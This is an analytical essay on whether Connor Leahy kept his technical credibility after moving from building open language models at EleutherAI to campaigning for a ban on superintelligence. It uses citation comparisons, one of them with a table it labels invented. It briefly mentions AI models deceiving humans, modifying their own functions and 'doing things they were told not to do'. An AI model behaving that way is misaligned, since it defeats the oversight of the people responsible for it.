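# Whether technical credibility survives a turn from building AI models to public advocacy on AI risk

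## The people, their route from models to campaigns, and what credibility means here

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher and entrepreneur. He first became known for helping to build open copies of OpenAI's language models (neural networks trained to predict text), and later for campaigning to have the most advanced AI outlawed. In between, he ran Conjecture, a startup that worked on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. He entered machine learning without the usual academic credentials, so his reputation rested on what he had built. His career is therefore a good test of whether machine-learning researchers keep crediting the technical work of people who made their names building AI and then turned to warning the public about it, or come to see them as activists whose technical judgement counts for less.

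### Leahy's route

In 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version. Leahy, then a student, built a setup in his dormitory room to train a similar model. Researchers call such an independent rebuilding a replication.

In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI as a group on the chat service Discord. They wanted an open version of GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. Volunteers did the work, at first on computing time that Google lent to researchers and later on hardware from the cloud company CoreWeave. They released The Pile, a large collection of training text, in December 2020, followed by the models GPT-Neo in March 2021, GPT-J-6B that June and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The last two models have six and twenty billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Anyone could download the models,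 study them and build products on them.

Leahy announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022. The EA Forum's *Conjecture* entry, on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a for-profit company with headquarters in London whose founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI. Its investors included the technology founders Patrick and John Collison, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy's money is a small piece of evidence that at least one prominent machine-learning researcher thought well of the team in 2022, although people back startups for many reasons. The Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)* page names Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour as founders and gives three initial research directions: new ways of reasoning about large language models, the history and philosophy of alignment, and interpretability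 that would scale to large systems. (Interpretability is research on what the internal computations of a neural network represent and do.)

In March 2023, EleutherAI had just become a non-profit institute led by Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and Leahy was no longer among its leaders. That month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By that autumn he was working with ControlAI, a new campaign group, to press governments for a pause on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work). In November he spoke at the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain. He remained chief executive of Conjecture throughout. In March 2026 he announced, in a retrospective on the company, that Conjecture was winding down and that he would join ControlAI,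 which he had been advising, as its US Director. ControlAI confirms the post in its account of its American work.

Leahy's turn has no single date, because for three years he ran an alignment company and campaigned at the same time. Much of the result of any before-and-after comparison of his reputation therefore depends on where the dividing line is drawn. A line at March 2023 puts the EleutherAI models and one year of Conjecture in the earlier period, while a line at March 2026 leaves less than a year in the later one, too little for citations or invitations to show much. Leahy already saw AI as dangerous before 2023, since Conjecture was an alignment company from the start. He later changed how he spent his time and what remedy he asked for.

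### Alfour, Shimi and Miotti

Three other people took part of the same route. Gabriel Alfour co-founded Conjecture and, with Leahy, wrote its main safety proposal, cognitive emulation. Adam Shimi ran Refine there in 2022, an incubator intended to produce new independent thinkers on alignment. LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, lists on its *Conjecture (org)* page his essay on how alignment researchers should reason about their problem. He later joined ControlAI as a policy researcher. Andrea Miotti, also formerly of Conjecture, is ControlAI's founder and chief executive, according to its *About Us* page. The three later published *The Compendium* with Leahy and their colleague Chris Scammell, describing it on LessWrong as a collection of the most important arguments about the risk.

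Of the four, only Leahy has a documented record of building language models before Conjecture. GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX-20B do not list Alfour, Shimi or Miotti as authors. They may have trained models elsewhere, and a co-founder of an AI company has presumably been close to the work, but neither Shimi nor Miotti is known to have held a job training models. Sid Black, who is listed first on both EleutherAI models, went with Leahy as far as Conjecture.

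Very few model builders, perhaps only one, have therefore become full-time campaigners by this route. Alfour, Shimi and Miotti can still gain or lose the respect of alignment researchers, but they have no known reputation for building famous models that campaigning could damage. A harsh remark about one of them is therefore weak evidence of what happens to campaigners who do have that reputation.

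### What the campaigners ask for

ControlAI is a non-profit in Britain and the United States. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a tax category for social-welfare organisations that are free to lobby. Its staff brief lawmakers, draft legislation, seek press coverage, make videos and help citizens write to their representatives. It does not do machine-learning research, so Leahy could no longer be expected to produce any after he moved there in 2026.

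The campaign's demand has hardened since 2023, from a pause to a ban. A pause is a temporary halt to training more powerful models. The one proposed in the 2023 letter would have left all existing systems in use and expired unless renewed. A ban, as the campaigners now use the term, is a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. It would depend on what a system can do and would not need an end date. An October 2025 statement, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, asked for an intermediate form, a prohibition that governments would lift only after "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

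ControlAI now wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence because it argues that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. For the same reason, it declines to support moratoriums on data centres, which it thinks leave the extinction risk unchanged. This programme is narrower than opposition to AI in general, so "anti-AI" is an inaccurate description of Leahy's position.

ControlAI says on its *Superintelligent AI* page that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 UK lawmakers and over 30 Canadian ones support its campaign. In the US, where Leahy is in charge, it counts more than 100 briefings since mid-2025, but that figure includes both members of Congress and their staff. The UK number also needs some care. When the campaign passed 100 supporters there in December 2025, California Insider's headline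 described it as a call for regulations on advanced AI, and regulation is much easier to sign up to than a ban.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Britain had its own bill by then.

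The American bill would both ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms.

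According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than greatly exceeding it, and is closer to what most researchers call artificial general intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. Still, a researcher could favour a ban on superintelligence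 as ControlAI describes it but object to this bill's wording.

Reactions to the bill did not divide neatly between researchers and activists. In an Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress but had support from several employees of leading AI companies. They included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposed the bill and called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' worry about superintelligence, praised them but asked for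 something "more measured".

Miotti published an opinion piece in TIME, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), on the day of the unveiling. ControlAI has drafted bills for both countries, but neither Sanders's announcement nor the Associated Press report mentions ControlAI or Leahy having any part in this one. The bill is evidence that the idea of a ban has spread, but it is very little evidence of what anybody thinks of Leahy.

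The endorsements from inside the companies are more useful because they separate the opinion that governments should ban superintelligence from the job of campaigning full-time. Leahy combines the two, while Cerón Uribe holds the opinion and still works as a researcher. If Leahy's peers have stopped treating him as one of them, the opinion alone is unlikely to be the reason, unless they treat Cerón Uribe the same way.

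### Three meanings of credibility

People who argue about whether a campaigner is "still credible" often mean different things by it. One is credit for past work, meaning that researchers still use, cite and attribute what the person built. Another is standing as a researcher, meaning that researchers count the person as a current member of their field. A third is trust in present claims, meaning that researchers give weight to what the person now says about AI risk.

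A person can grant Leahy some of these and not others. A doctoral student might run an experiment on GPT-NeoX-20B and cite the paper, which Leahy co-wrote. Later, while helping to choose reviewers for a technical workshop, she might respond to a colleague who suggests him by saying that he has been out of research for too long. He would still have credit with her, but not standing. He would also keep her trust if she thought he was right about superintelligence, though she might instead consider him a fine engineer with foolish ideas about the future.

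Each kind of credibility needs different evidence. The evidence for credit is that researchers keep using the models and citing the people who made them. Signs of lost credit would be researchers using the models without naming those people, or switching to equivalent models for no technical reason. But a citation credits everyone listed on a paper, so a high count for GPT-NeoX-20B credits Black and Biderman at least as much as Leahy, and could stay high even if every reader disliked him.

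Researchers show a person's standing by asking them to review or co-write papers, speak on a technical subject, or take a research job, and by how they describe the person in writing. Since March 2026 "activist" has been a fair description of Leahy's job, so someone who uses the word may mean no more than that. Reclassification here means a change in how researchers describe someone, from fellow researcher to activist, that lowers the weight they give to the person's technical judgement. Establishing it requires an earlier description to compare with the later one, and some sign that researchers do give the person's judgement less weight than before.

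Trust is the hardest of the three to observe, because disagreement looks so much like distrust. Plenty of researchers rejected the idea of extinction from AI long before Leahy campaigned on it, and their rejecting it from him now costs him nothing he had. Better evidence of lost trust would be a researcher who accepts a claim from a colleague and waves away the same claim from Leahy. The kind of claim makes a difference as well. In September 2026 he said that AI models had been observed "doing things they were told not to do", which others can check against records of the incidents, whoever says it. Nobody can yet check a forecast that superintelligence would end humanity, so listeners have to lean more on their opinion of the forecaster. If campaigning damages trust, it ought to do so first with claims of that second sort. (The support of 125 British lawmakers does not bear on any of this.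 It measures the trust of politicians.)

If one of the three did fall after 2023, the campaigning might not be the cause. Language models go out of date quickly, and researchers would have moved from GPT-J to newer and stronger models whether or not Leahy campaigned. Researchers lose standing when they stop publishing, whatever they do instead, and many fade from their field after going into management. Leahy had become the chief executive of a company a year before he signed the pause letter. Some alignment researchers also criticised Conjecture's research on its merits, and a reader persuaded by them would have thought less of Leahy even if he had never campaigned.

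The causation could even run the other way, since a person whose research is going badly has more reason to try something else. Leahy's initial standing is also unknown, because nobody surveyed machine-learning researchers about him in 2022. He was then a young man without a doctorate, known for open models he had built with many other people, and some of his peers may never have given him the standing he is now supposed to have lost. The nearest substitute for that survey is a comparison with colleagues who started at EleutherAI with him and did not go on to campaign.

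## The technical record before the campaigning

The work behind Leahy's early reputation is public. In 2019 he tried to replicate GPT-2 and reported that the attempt had failed. EleutherAI later released a collection of training text and three language models, and his contribution to these ranged from substantial to none.

### The 2019 copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Some outsiders suspected a publicity stunt. A more patient reply on the website fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI was wrong.

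On 6 June Leahy announced that he had trained a copy of the full model and would make it public on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He was then a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May, and had done most of the work in a university computer lab (in later accounts, he worked in his dormitory room). A Google programme for researchers lent him the chips, including a cluster he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's machine. He had never before used those chips or a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2.

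He published his code the same day, with two smaller models and a list of ways his training differed from OpenAI's. He had gathered his own text from the web, favoured long documents, and adjusted the parameters with a method that used less memory. OpenAI had not published its training code, so he had to guess other settings.

The copy turned out to be far worse than the original. Leahy said so a week later, on 13 June, in a short correction called *Addendum*. OpenAI had helped him to compare the two models on three standard tests:

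| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

These scores are perplexities, and lower is better. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's loss, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. Perplexity is e to the power ℓ. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically assigned the right word a probability of about 12 per cent, and Leahy's copy assigned it less than 1 per cent.

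Leahy concluded that as a generator of text his model was probably not even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which has about a twelfth as many parameters. (OpenAI called that version 117M, for 117 million parameters, but said later, in the notes to *gpt 2*, that the count was wrong.)

He also explained that he had fooled himself by letting his training and evaluation data mix. A model can partly recall passages it was trained on instead of predicting each next word, so its loss on them is lower than it would be on new text, and the score overstates the model's ability. In his first post, Leahy had written that he saw little reason to keep training and evaluation text apart. He had trained on all the long documents, and held back some of the shorter ones only because he forgot to include them.

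His code for computing the scores was also faulty, though he did not say what the fault was, and he admitted to using metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. A bug can make a score better or worse, but bugs that improve scores tend to go unfixed, because programmers are more likely to look for a mistake after a terrible score than after the one they hoped for.

Comparisons of perplexity can mislead when the units differ. Suppose a model reads a 1,000-word text as 1,300 tokens, with a total loss of 3,900. The loss is 3 per token or 3.9 per word, which gives a perplexity of about 20 or 49 respectively. Comparing the per-token figure with a rival's per-word figure would make the model look more than twice as good as it was. To avoid this, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, preferred bits per byte, which is (L_T / L_B) × ℓ / ln 2, where L_T and L_B are the text's length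 in tokens and in bytes, and ℓ is the loss per token. The number of bytes doesn't depend on how a model splits the text into tokens.

Another error probably made Leahy's model look worse than it was. The writing samples he had published came from a version about halfway through training, so readers were judging a different model from the one he had announced. Models usually write better by the end of training.

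His biggest mistake, though, was to assume the model was good because he had as much hardware as OpenAI and had made his code as close to the paper as he could. By his own account, he got cold feet when he realised what he might have, and acted rashly. In June he thought he had found the causes of the poor performance and could easily fix them. Writing later as ConnorJL in *GPT2*, the public repository for his code, he told users that he had not managed to match the original and did not know why.

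On the day of the correction, Leahy dropped his plan to release the model. The OpenAI researchers Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu had talked with him for an hour, which he appreciated, but it was Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation in Berkeley, who changed his mind. Leahy came to think that somebody would one day build a dangerous model, and that researchers would then need an established habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. He thought that publishing over OpenAI's objections would weaken that habit even if his own model was harmless. He called his decision mostly symbolic.

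Leahy released his copy of GPT-2 in November 2019, about a week after OpenAI released the full model. *GPT2 by ConnorJL*, an entry in SourcePulse's directory of software projects, lists the 1.5-billion-parameter model along with the warning about its performance.

Leahy had only partly replicated GPT-2, and other beginners had done better by then. *OpenGPT-2*, by two master's students with no experience of language modelling, reported reproducing many of OpenAI's results. The students released their model and argued that withholding GPT-2 could only work if it was hard to copy, which they had shown it was not. So a student with borrowed chips could replicate GPT-2 in 2019.

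People who followed the episode drew opposite conclusions about Leahy. In one online discussion that summer, a participant suggested that the failure must have embarrassed him and that he had withheld the model partly to save face. Leahy had written that the failure, if anything, tempted him to publish, because most of the safety worries had gone. Another participant was delighted that someone who disagreed with OpenAI had asked for objections, read them all and given way.

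If a second-hand report is accurate, at least one researcher remembered the weak testing. In 2022 an interviewer who had talked with Leahy for three hours wrote in an online comment that an unnamed OpenAI employee had met Leahy around 2019 and mostly remembered that the model lacked careful benchmarking. The interviewer thought this missed the point, because Leahy had little experience of deep learning, had not expected the project to go anywhere and had spent about two weeks on it. Leahy's inexperience is well documented, but his own estimate of 200 hours comes to five weeks of full-time work rather than two. Someone who announces a release date for a model should also check first that it works, even if he expects little to come of it.

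One unnamed person's recollection is weak evidence, and it adds nothing to what Leahy had already confessed. It is useful here because it dates from 2022, before Leahy signed the pause letter.

### What EleutherAI built

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI offered it only through a commercial service. Customers could send it text and get text back, but they could not examine the network. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast on AI and open-source software, Leahy recalled half-jokingly suggesting on a chat server that it would be fun to build such a model, and someone took him seriously. He thought only a few dozen people knew how to do it at the time, all of them inside large companies.

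He argued for the project on economic grounds. Training a large model is extremely expensive, but running experiments on a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. If a group of volunteers could somehow pay for the training once, academics and safety researchers with small budgets could run the experiments.

Gao and colleagues first built the Pile, a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and Wikipedia. They then trained models of GPT-2's size on the Pile and on two collections of ordinary web pages. The models trained on the Pile did better on all of its components. This was expected, because the test text came from the same sources as the training text, but they also did better on separate tests. Other teams could now train a language model without spending months gathering and cleaning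 text.

Gao and colleagues warned users that some documents might appear in both the training and the test portions. Similar overlap had spoiled Leahy's scores in 2019, but this time the warning came with the data. The collection also had a legal weakness, because one of its largest parts, Books3, was a copy of the books on a private file-sharing site.

GPT-Neo had up to 2.7 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-2, and GPT-J-6B more than doubled that. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, who created GPT-J-6B, ran two of the main operations in each layer side by side instead of one after the other. This made training about 15 per cent faster in their software, with little difference in the results. GPT-NeoX-20B has almost the same design on a larger scale.

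*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022), the report on that last model, is the best record of how good EleutherAI had become. The group trained the model on 96 Nvidia A100 chips owned by CoreWeave. Leahy said the volunteers helped the company test its hardware and in return could train their models on it. To the group's knowledge, nobody had made a larger model of this type freely available. But it was not at the frontier. By the group's own count, it was the thirteenth-largest such model in existence, and GPT-3 was nearly nine times its size.

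Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook's FairSeq project on 32 evaluations. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22, worse on four, and about the same on six. Adding five worked examples before each question raised its average score by about 0.06, against 0.02 for the FairSeq model. It did badly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, and the researchers could not explain why.

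They were open about what had gone wrong. A coding error made each layer rescale its inputs twice, separately, when the design called for one shared rescaling. By the time anyone noticed, training was too far along to restart, and smaller experiments suggested the error did no harm. They had also made many of their design choices to improve the model's programming ability, then found they could not afford to test it.

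The builders made these measurements themselves, as Leahy had in 2019, but anyone could now download the finished model to repeat them or examine its inner workings. It could run on two high-end gaming graphics cards, and researchers studying how a network changes as it learns could download copies saved every 1,000 steps of its 150,000-step training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, commented on drafts of the paper. People of their standing seldom give time to work they consider amateurish, though their comments were not an endorsement.

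### How much of it was Leahy's

EleutherAI's papers had long author lists, and two of them came with statements of who did what.

| Work | Named authors | Leahy's recorded part |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of GPT-2 (2019) | 1 | Sole author |
| The Pile | 12 | Wrote the analysis of what it meant for alignment, and model training code |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | Fourth in the list |
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | None |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 17 | Worked on the implications for alignment, with three others |

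The Pile lists Leahy last, a position that often indicates the head of the laboratory in machine-learning papers but does not here. Gao led the project, and Leahy shares credit for training code with Gao and Black. For GPT-Neo, the only evidence is the order of names (Black, Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy, Biderman), which reveals little about who wrote what.

The record for GPT-NeoX-20B is much clearer. Black was lead developer, and Biderman was lead scientist and project manager. "GPT-NeoX-20B" divides the work under ten headings and lists Leahy under only one, in the part on broader impacts. He is not listed under training infrastructure, scaling or evaluation. An equal split would give him a seventeenth of the credit, which overstates his share of the engineering. Because other people ran the tests, the paper's careful reporting is not evidence that Leahy had become a more careful experimenter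 since 2019, though he may well have.

Contribution statements leave out most of what an organiser does. Leahy proposed the project, co-founded EleutherAI, led it for much of its early life and spoke for it in public. In 2019 he had obtained a large amount of computing time from Google by asking for it, although he had no formal qualifications. EleutherAI trained GPT-Neo and GPT-J on chips from the same Google programme, and his experience of it presumably helped. Leahy compared managing the volunteers to herding cats, and said that dull jobs such as fixing bugs often went undone.

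Leahy therefore deserves, with Black and Gao, a large share of the credit for EleutherAI's existence. He also deserves a real but shared part of the credit for the code behind the Pile's experiments, probably a similar part for GPT-Neo, and very little for the design or training of the two larger models. He co-founded the group that built GPT-J, but it would be inaccurate to say that he built the model, which he credited to another contributor in the Open Source Initiative's interview.

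Short biographies are less careful. Improve the News Foundation's profile *Connor Leahy* says that he "reverse-engineered" GPT-2 at 24 and leaves out the correction. A researcher who believed the profile and later read the *Addendum* would think less of him for reasons unrelated to his campaigning.

At least one description of him predates the campaigning and can be compared with later ones. In 2021 The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038* introduced him as a machine learning researcher, a principal at EleutherAI and an employee of the company Aleph Alpha. But podcast hosts usually introduce guests kindly, so this is a poor guide to what other researchers would have called him.

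### The early dispute over releasing the models

EleutherAI also attracted criticism for publishing its models at all. Many people who worried about advanced AI thought open models would draw more money and talent into building stronger ones, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Leahy answered that 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the only real secret was that such a model was possible. He also argued that if a few hackers could build one, the Russian government could too, and would have little need for EleutherAI's help to spread disinformation.

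This is hard to reconcile with his argument for building the models. If open release matters because most researchers could never train such a model, it must also matter to spammers and fraudsters who could never train one. Black and colleagues thought that withholding models from the public did nothing to restrain the governments and companies able to afford a large model, which they considered far more dangerous than a random individual. That is a reasonable answer for a model well behind the frontier. They accepted that the case for release depended on the circumstances, and urged anyone with a more powerful model to think carefully about what to release and when.

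The interviewer who had defended Leahy's copy of GPT-2 tried to quantify the harms and benefits of his work, using the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as the unit. The interviewer put the Pile at 0.1 to 0.4 units of harm, and GPT-J anywhere from 0.4 units of harm to 0.2 of benefit. The largest benefits came from machine-learning researchers who learned about alignment at EleutherAI and began working on it. The total ranged from 1 unit of harm to more than 3 of benefit. The inputs were guesses, and the interviewer added up the ends of the separate ranges while admitting that probabilities do not combine that way. The exercise mainly shows that in 2022 a sympathetic observer could not rule out that Leahy's best-known work had done net harm.

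The interviewer also asked what choice the founders had once volunteers had spent months on the models. Another commenter replied that this was a good description of how people drift into making catastrophes more likely.

Some critics also saw inconsistency. Leahy withheld a model in 2019, helped release several in 2021 and 2022, then founded a company that kept its research private by default. He has replied many times that EleutherAI, while he ran it, never held that everything should be open. He says it judged each case separately, kept some discoveries to itself and would have refused to publish a model far beyond anything that existed. The paper on GPT-NeoX-20B supports him on the general principle.

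The original dispute now looks minor. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of that class at about $20. He was commenting on an essay by Clark, one of the three people from OpenAI who had spoken to Leahy in 2019. Clark said of the decision to withhold GPT-2 that a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

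By the end of 2022, a researcher could already have doubted Leahy's rigour because of the GPT-2 scores, his judgement because of the open models, or his share in the engineering because of the contribution statements. When critics of Conjecture raised the GPT-2 errors again in 2023, they were repeating what he had published about himself four years earlier. His campaigning cannot have caused doubts that predate it, but it could have made them weigh more. Good evidence of that would be a researcher who knew about the faulty scores in 2019, continued to treat Leahy as a colleague, and began to hold the scores against him only after he called for a pause.

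## Whether researchers kept using and citing the work

Credit for past work is easier to observe than standing or trust, because researchers who use someone's dataset or model normally cite it. If Leahy lost that credit because of his campaigning, citations to his work should have fallen after March 2023 faster than expected for work of that age.

### Use after 2023

EleutherAI's website still names Leahy as a founder. It also reports that its models have been downloaded more than 100 million times and that its research has led to over 200 papers. These totals are of little use for judging Leahy's credibility, because EleutherAI does not split them by year and both include work he had no part in. Downloads can also overstate use, since a single server that fetches a model each time it restarts can add thousands.

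GPT-NeoX, the software used to train GPT-NeoX-20B, has outlasted the model. EleutherAI lists the software among the tools it still maintains for other researchers. Its recommended citation names 15 people in roughly alphabetical order, including Leahy, so a team that trains a model with GPT-NeoX and cites it that way still credits him.

Many researchers use Leahy's work only indirectly. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models for studying how networks change during training. The Pythia team trained them with the GPT-NeoX software on the Pile dataset, but Leahy was not an author of the Pythia paper. Someone who experiments on Pythia today will cite that paper and may not cite the software or the dataset. Sociologists of science call it obliteration by incorporation when a contribution becomes so basic that people stop citing it. Leahy could therefore lose citations because his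 work became widely used.

The Pile also stayed in use at companies with money to build their own datasets. In October 2023, seven months after Leahy signed the pause letter, Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of what the parts of a small language model represent. They had trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile.

Since then researchers have had a good reason, unrelated to Leahy, to avoid the Pile. In August 2023 an anti-piracy group got Books3, the Pile's collection of pirated books, taken offline. In July 2024 Proof News and Wired reported that the Pile also contained subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, and some of the videos' creators accused AI companies of theft. EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement in June 2025, the Common Pile, which contains only text whose licences allow its use for training.

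The controversy over Books3 began five months after the pause letter, so a decline in the Pile's use in late 2023 could equally be a reaction against Leahy or against the pirated books. GPT-NeoX-20B is better for a before-and-after comparison. It was trained on the same text, but researchers can download the finished model without copying any books.

### Citations before and after the pause letter

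Citation data published in the month Leahy signed the letter provide a good baseline. Zavrel (2023), in *Must read*, ranked the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022 by their Google Scholar counts. He also calculated how often each organisation's publications reached the top 100, and EleutherAI came second to OpenAI. (His first version, on 2 March, left EleutherAI out, and he corrected it five days later.) These figures don't measure what researchers thought of Leahy himself, but they show that researchers were citing his group's papers at an exceptional rate just before he began to campaign.

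The GitHub user sergicastellasape posted a table of citation counts for the individual papers. GPT-NeoX-20B ranked 56th, with 72 citations. The table is undated but probably comes from March, because it includes two papers that Zavrel added on 7 March, with the same counts as his. Some of its other counts differ from those in his article.

The same table covers two open models from around the same time. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, May 2022) describes Meta's OPT, which came in sizes up to 175 billion parameters. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, November 2022) presents a 176-billion-parameter model built by hundreds of researchers. Neither model is associated with a campaign for a pause or a ban.

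Later counts are available from Awesome LLM Papers, an online directory that does not give its source for them.

| Paper | Citations around March 2023 | Later count | Later count ÷ earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 72 | 297 | 4.1 |
| OPT | 187 | 835 | 4.5 |
| BLOOM | 39 | 616 | 15.8 |

The last column is not a true growth rate, because the two sets of counts come from different databases. Google Scholar includes theses, drafts and much else that other services leave out, so the real growth was probably larger. The rows can still be compared with each other if the directory finds the same fraction, *k*, of each paper's citations. Write N₀ and N₁ for the true earlier and later counts of GPT-NeoX-20B, and O₀ and O₁ for those of OPT. The relative growth of GPT-NeoX-20B is then

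R = (kN₁ / N₀) ÷ (kO₁ / O₀) = (N₁ / N₀) ÷ (O₁ / O₀)

and *k* cancels. An R of 1 would mean that the two papers had kept pace. With the counts in the table, R is 4.13 ÷ 4.47, or 0.92. If GPT-NeoX-20B had grown exactly as OPT did, it would have about 321 citations in the directory instead of 297.

A shortfall of 24 citations is well within what chance could produce. If citations are independent of each other, the standard error of the logarithm of R is roughly the square root of 1/72 + 1/187 + 1/297 + 1/835, or 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent range for R of about 0.7 to 1.25. The range should be wider than this because researchers copy references from one another, so citations are not independent. The comparison with OPT shows no loss of credit, but it could easily fail to detect a loss of a fifth.

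The comparison is also fragile because *k* may differ between the two papers. GPT-NeoX-20B appeared both as a preprint and in workshop proceedings, and databases differ in whether they combine citations to the two versions. Rankless' *Leo Gao*, a 2026 profile that uses the open database OpenAlex, lists 235 citations for the paper, fewer than the directory does. If the right number to compare with OPT's 835 were 200, R would fall to 0.62 and GPT-NeoX-20B would seem to have lost more than a third of its expected citations. BLOOM's count varies even more, from 616 in the directory to 2,401 on another site, UPDF AI.

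When GPT-NeoX-20B is compared with BLOOM, R is only 0.26, mostly because BLOOM's report was newer. It was about four months old in March 2023 and had barely begun to collect citations, so its count was bound to multiply quickly. It was also already gaining about ten citations a month, against six or seven for GPT-NeoX-20B, before Leahy signed anything. BLOOM is also a poor control because EleutherAI's members contributed to it, so a researcher who had turned against the group might have turned against BLOOM as well.

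OPT is a better control, partly because both it and GPT-NeoX-20B lost users to Meta's Llama models. Meta announced the first of these in February 2023. They were much stronger for their size, and many researchers switched to them. This happened in the same months that Leahy became a public campaigner, so anyone who looked only at GPT-NeoX-20B could mistake the effect of Llama for an effect of his advocacy.

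### The same test with yearly figures

A running total of citations is a poor measure of whether researchers still cite a paper, because it never goes down. If every researcher had stopped citing GPT-NeoX-20B in 2025, its total would have stayed at the level its earlier citations had reached.

The directory listed 454 citations for the Pile (Gao and colleagues) in July 2025 and 467 in October. Thirteen citations in about 100 days is a rate of 47 a year, roughly half the paper's average since its release. A slowdown of that size is unremarkable for a dataset that is nearly five years old and has legal problems. The directory may also update its counts in batches, in which case a three-month rate means little.

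A proper test needs the number of new citations each year. The figures below are invented, to show how it would work.

| Year, from March to March | GPT-NeoX-20B (invented) | OPT (invented) | GPT-NeoX-20B per 100 for OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| 2023–24 | 120 | 300 | 40 |
| 2024–25 | 90 | 240 | 38 |
| 2025–26 | 60 | 150 | 40 |

In this example, GPT-NeoX-20B loses half its yearly citations between 2023–24 and 2025–26, but so does OPT, and the ratio in the last column hardly changes. Researchers are abandoning old models regardless of who made them, so the drop is not evidence that Leahy's activism reduced citations of his work.

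Suppose GPT-NeoX-20B had received only 30 citations in the final year. The expected number is 60 (OPT's 150 multiplied by the original ratio of 0.4), so this would be a halving. By the same approximation as before, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of 0.24. A halving is nearly three standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A smaller drop, to 45 citations, would be only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck. Comparing two papers with this many citations is enough to detect a collapse in citations, but would probably miss a modest drop.

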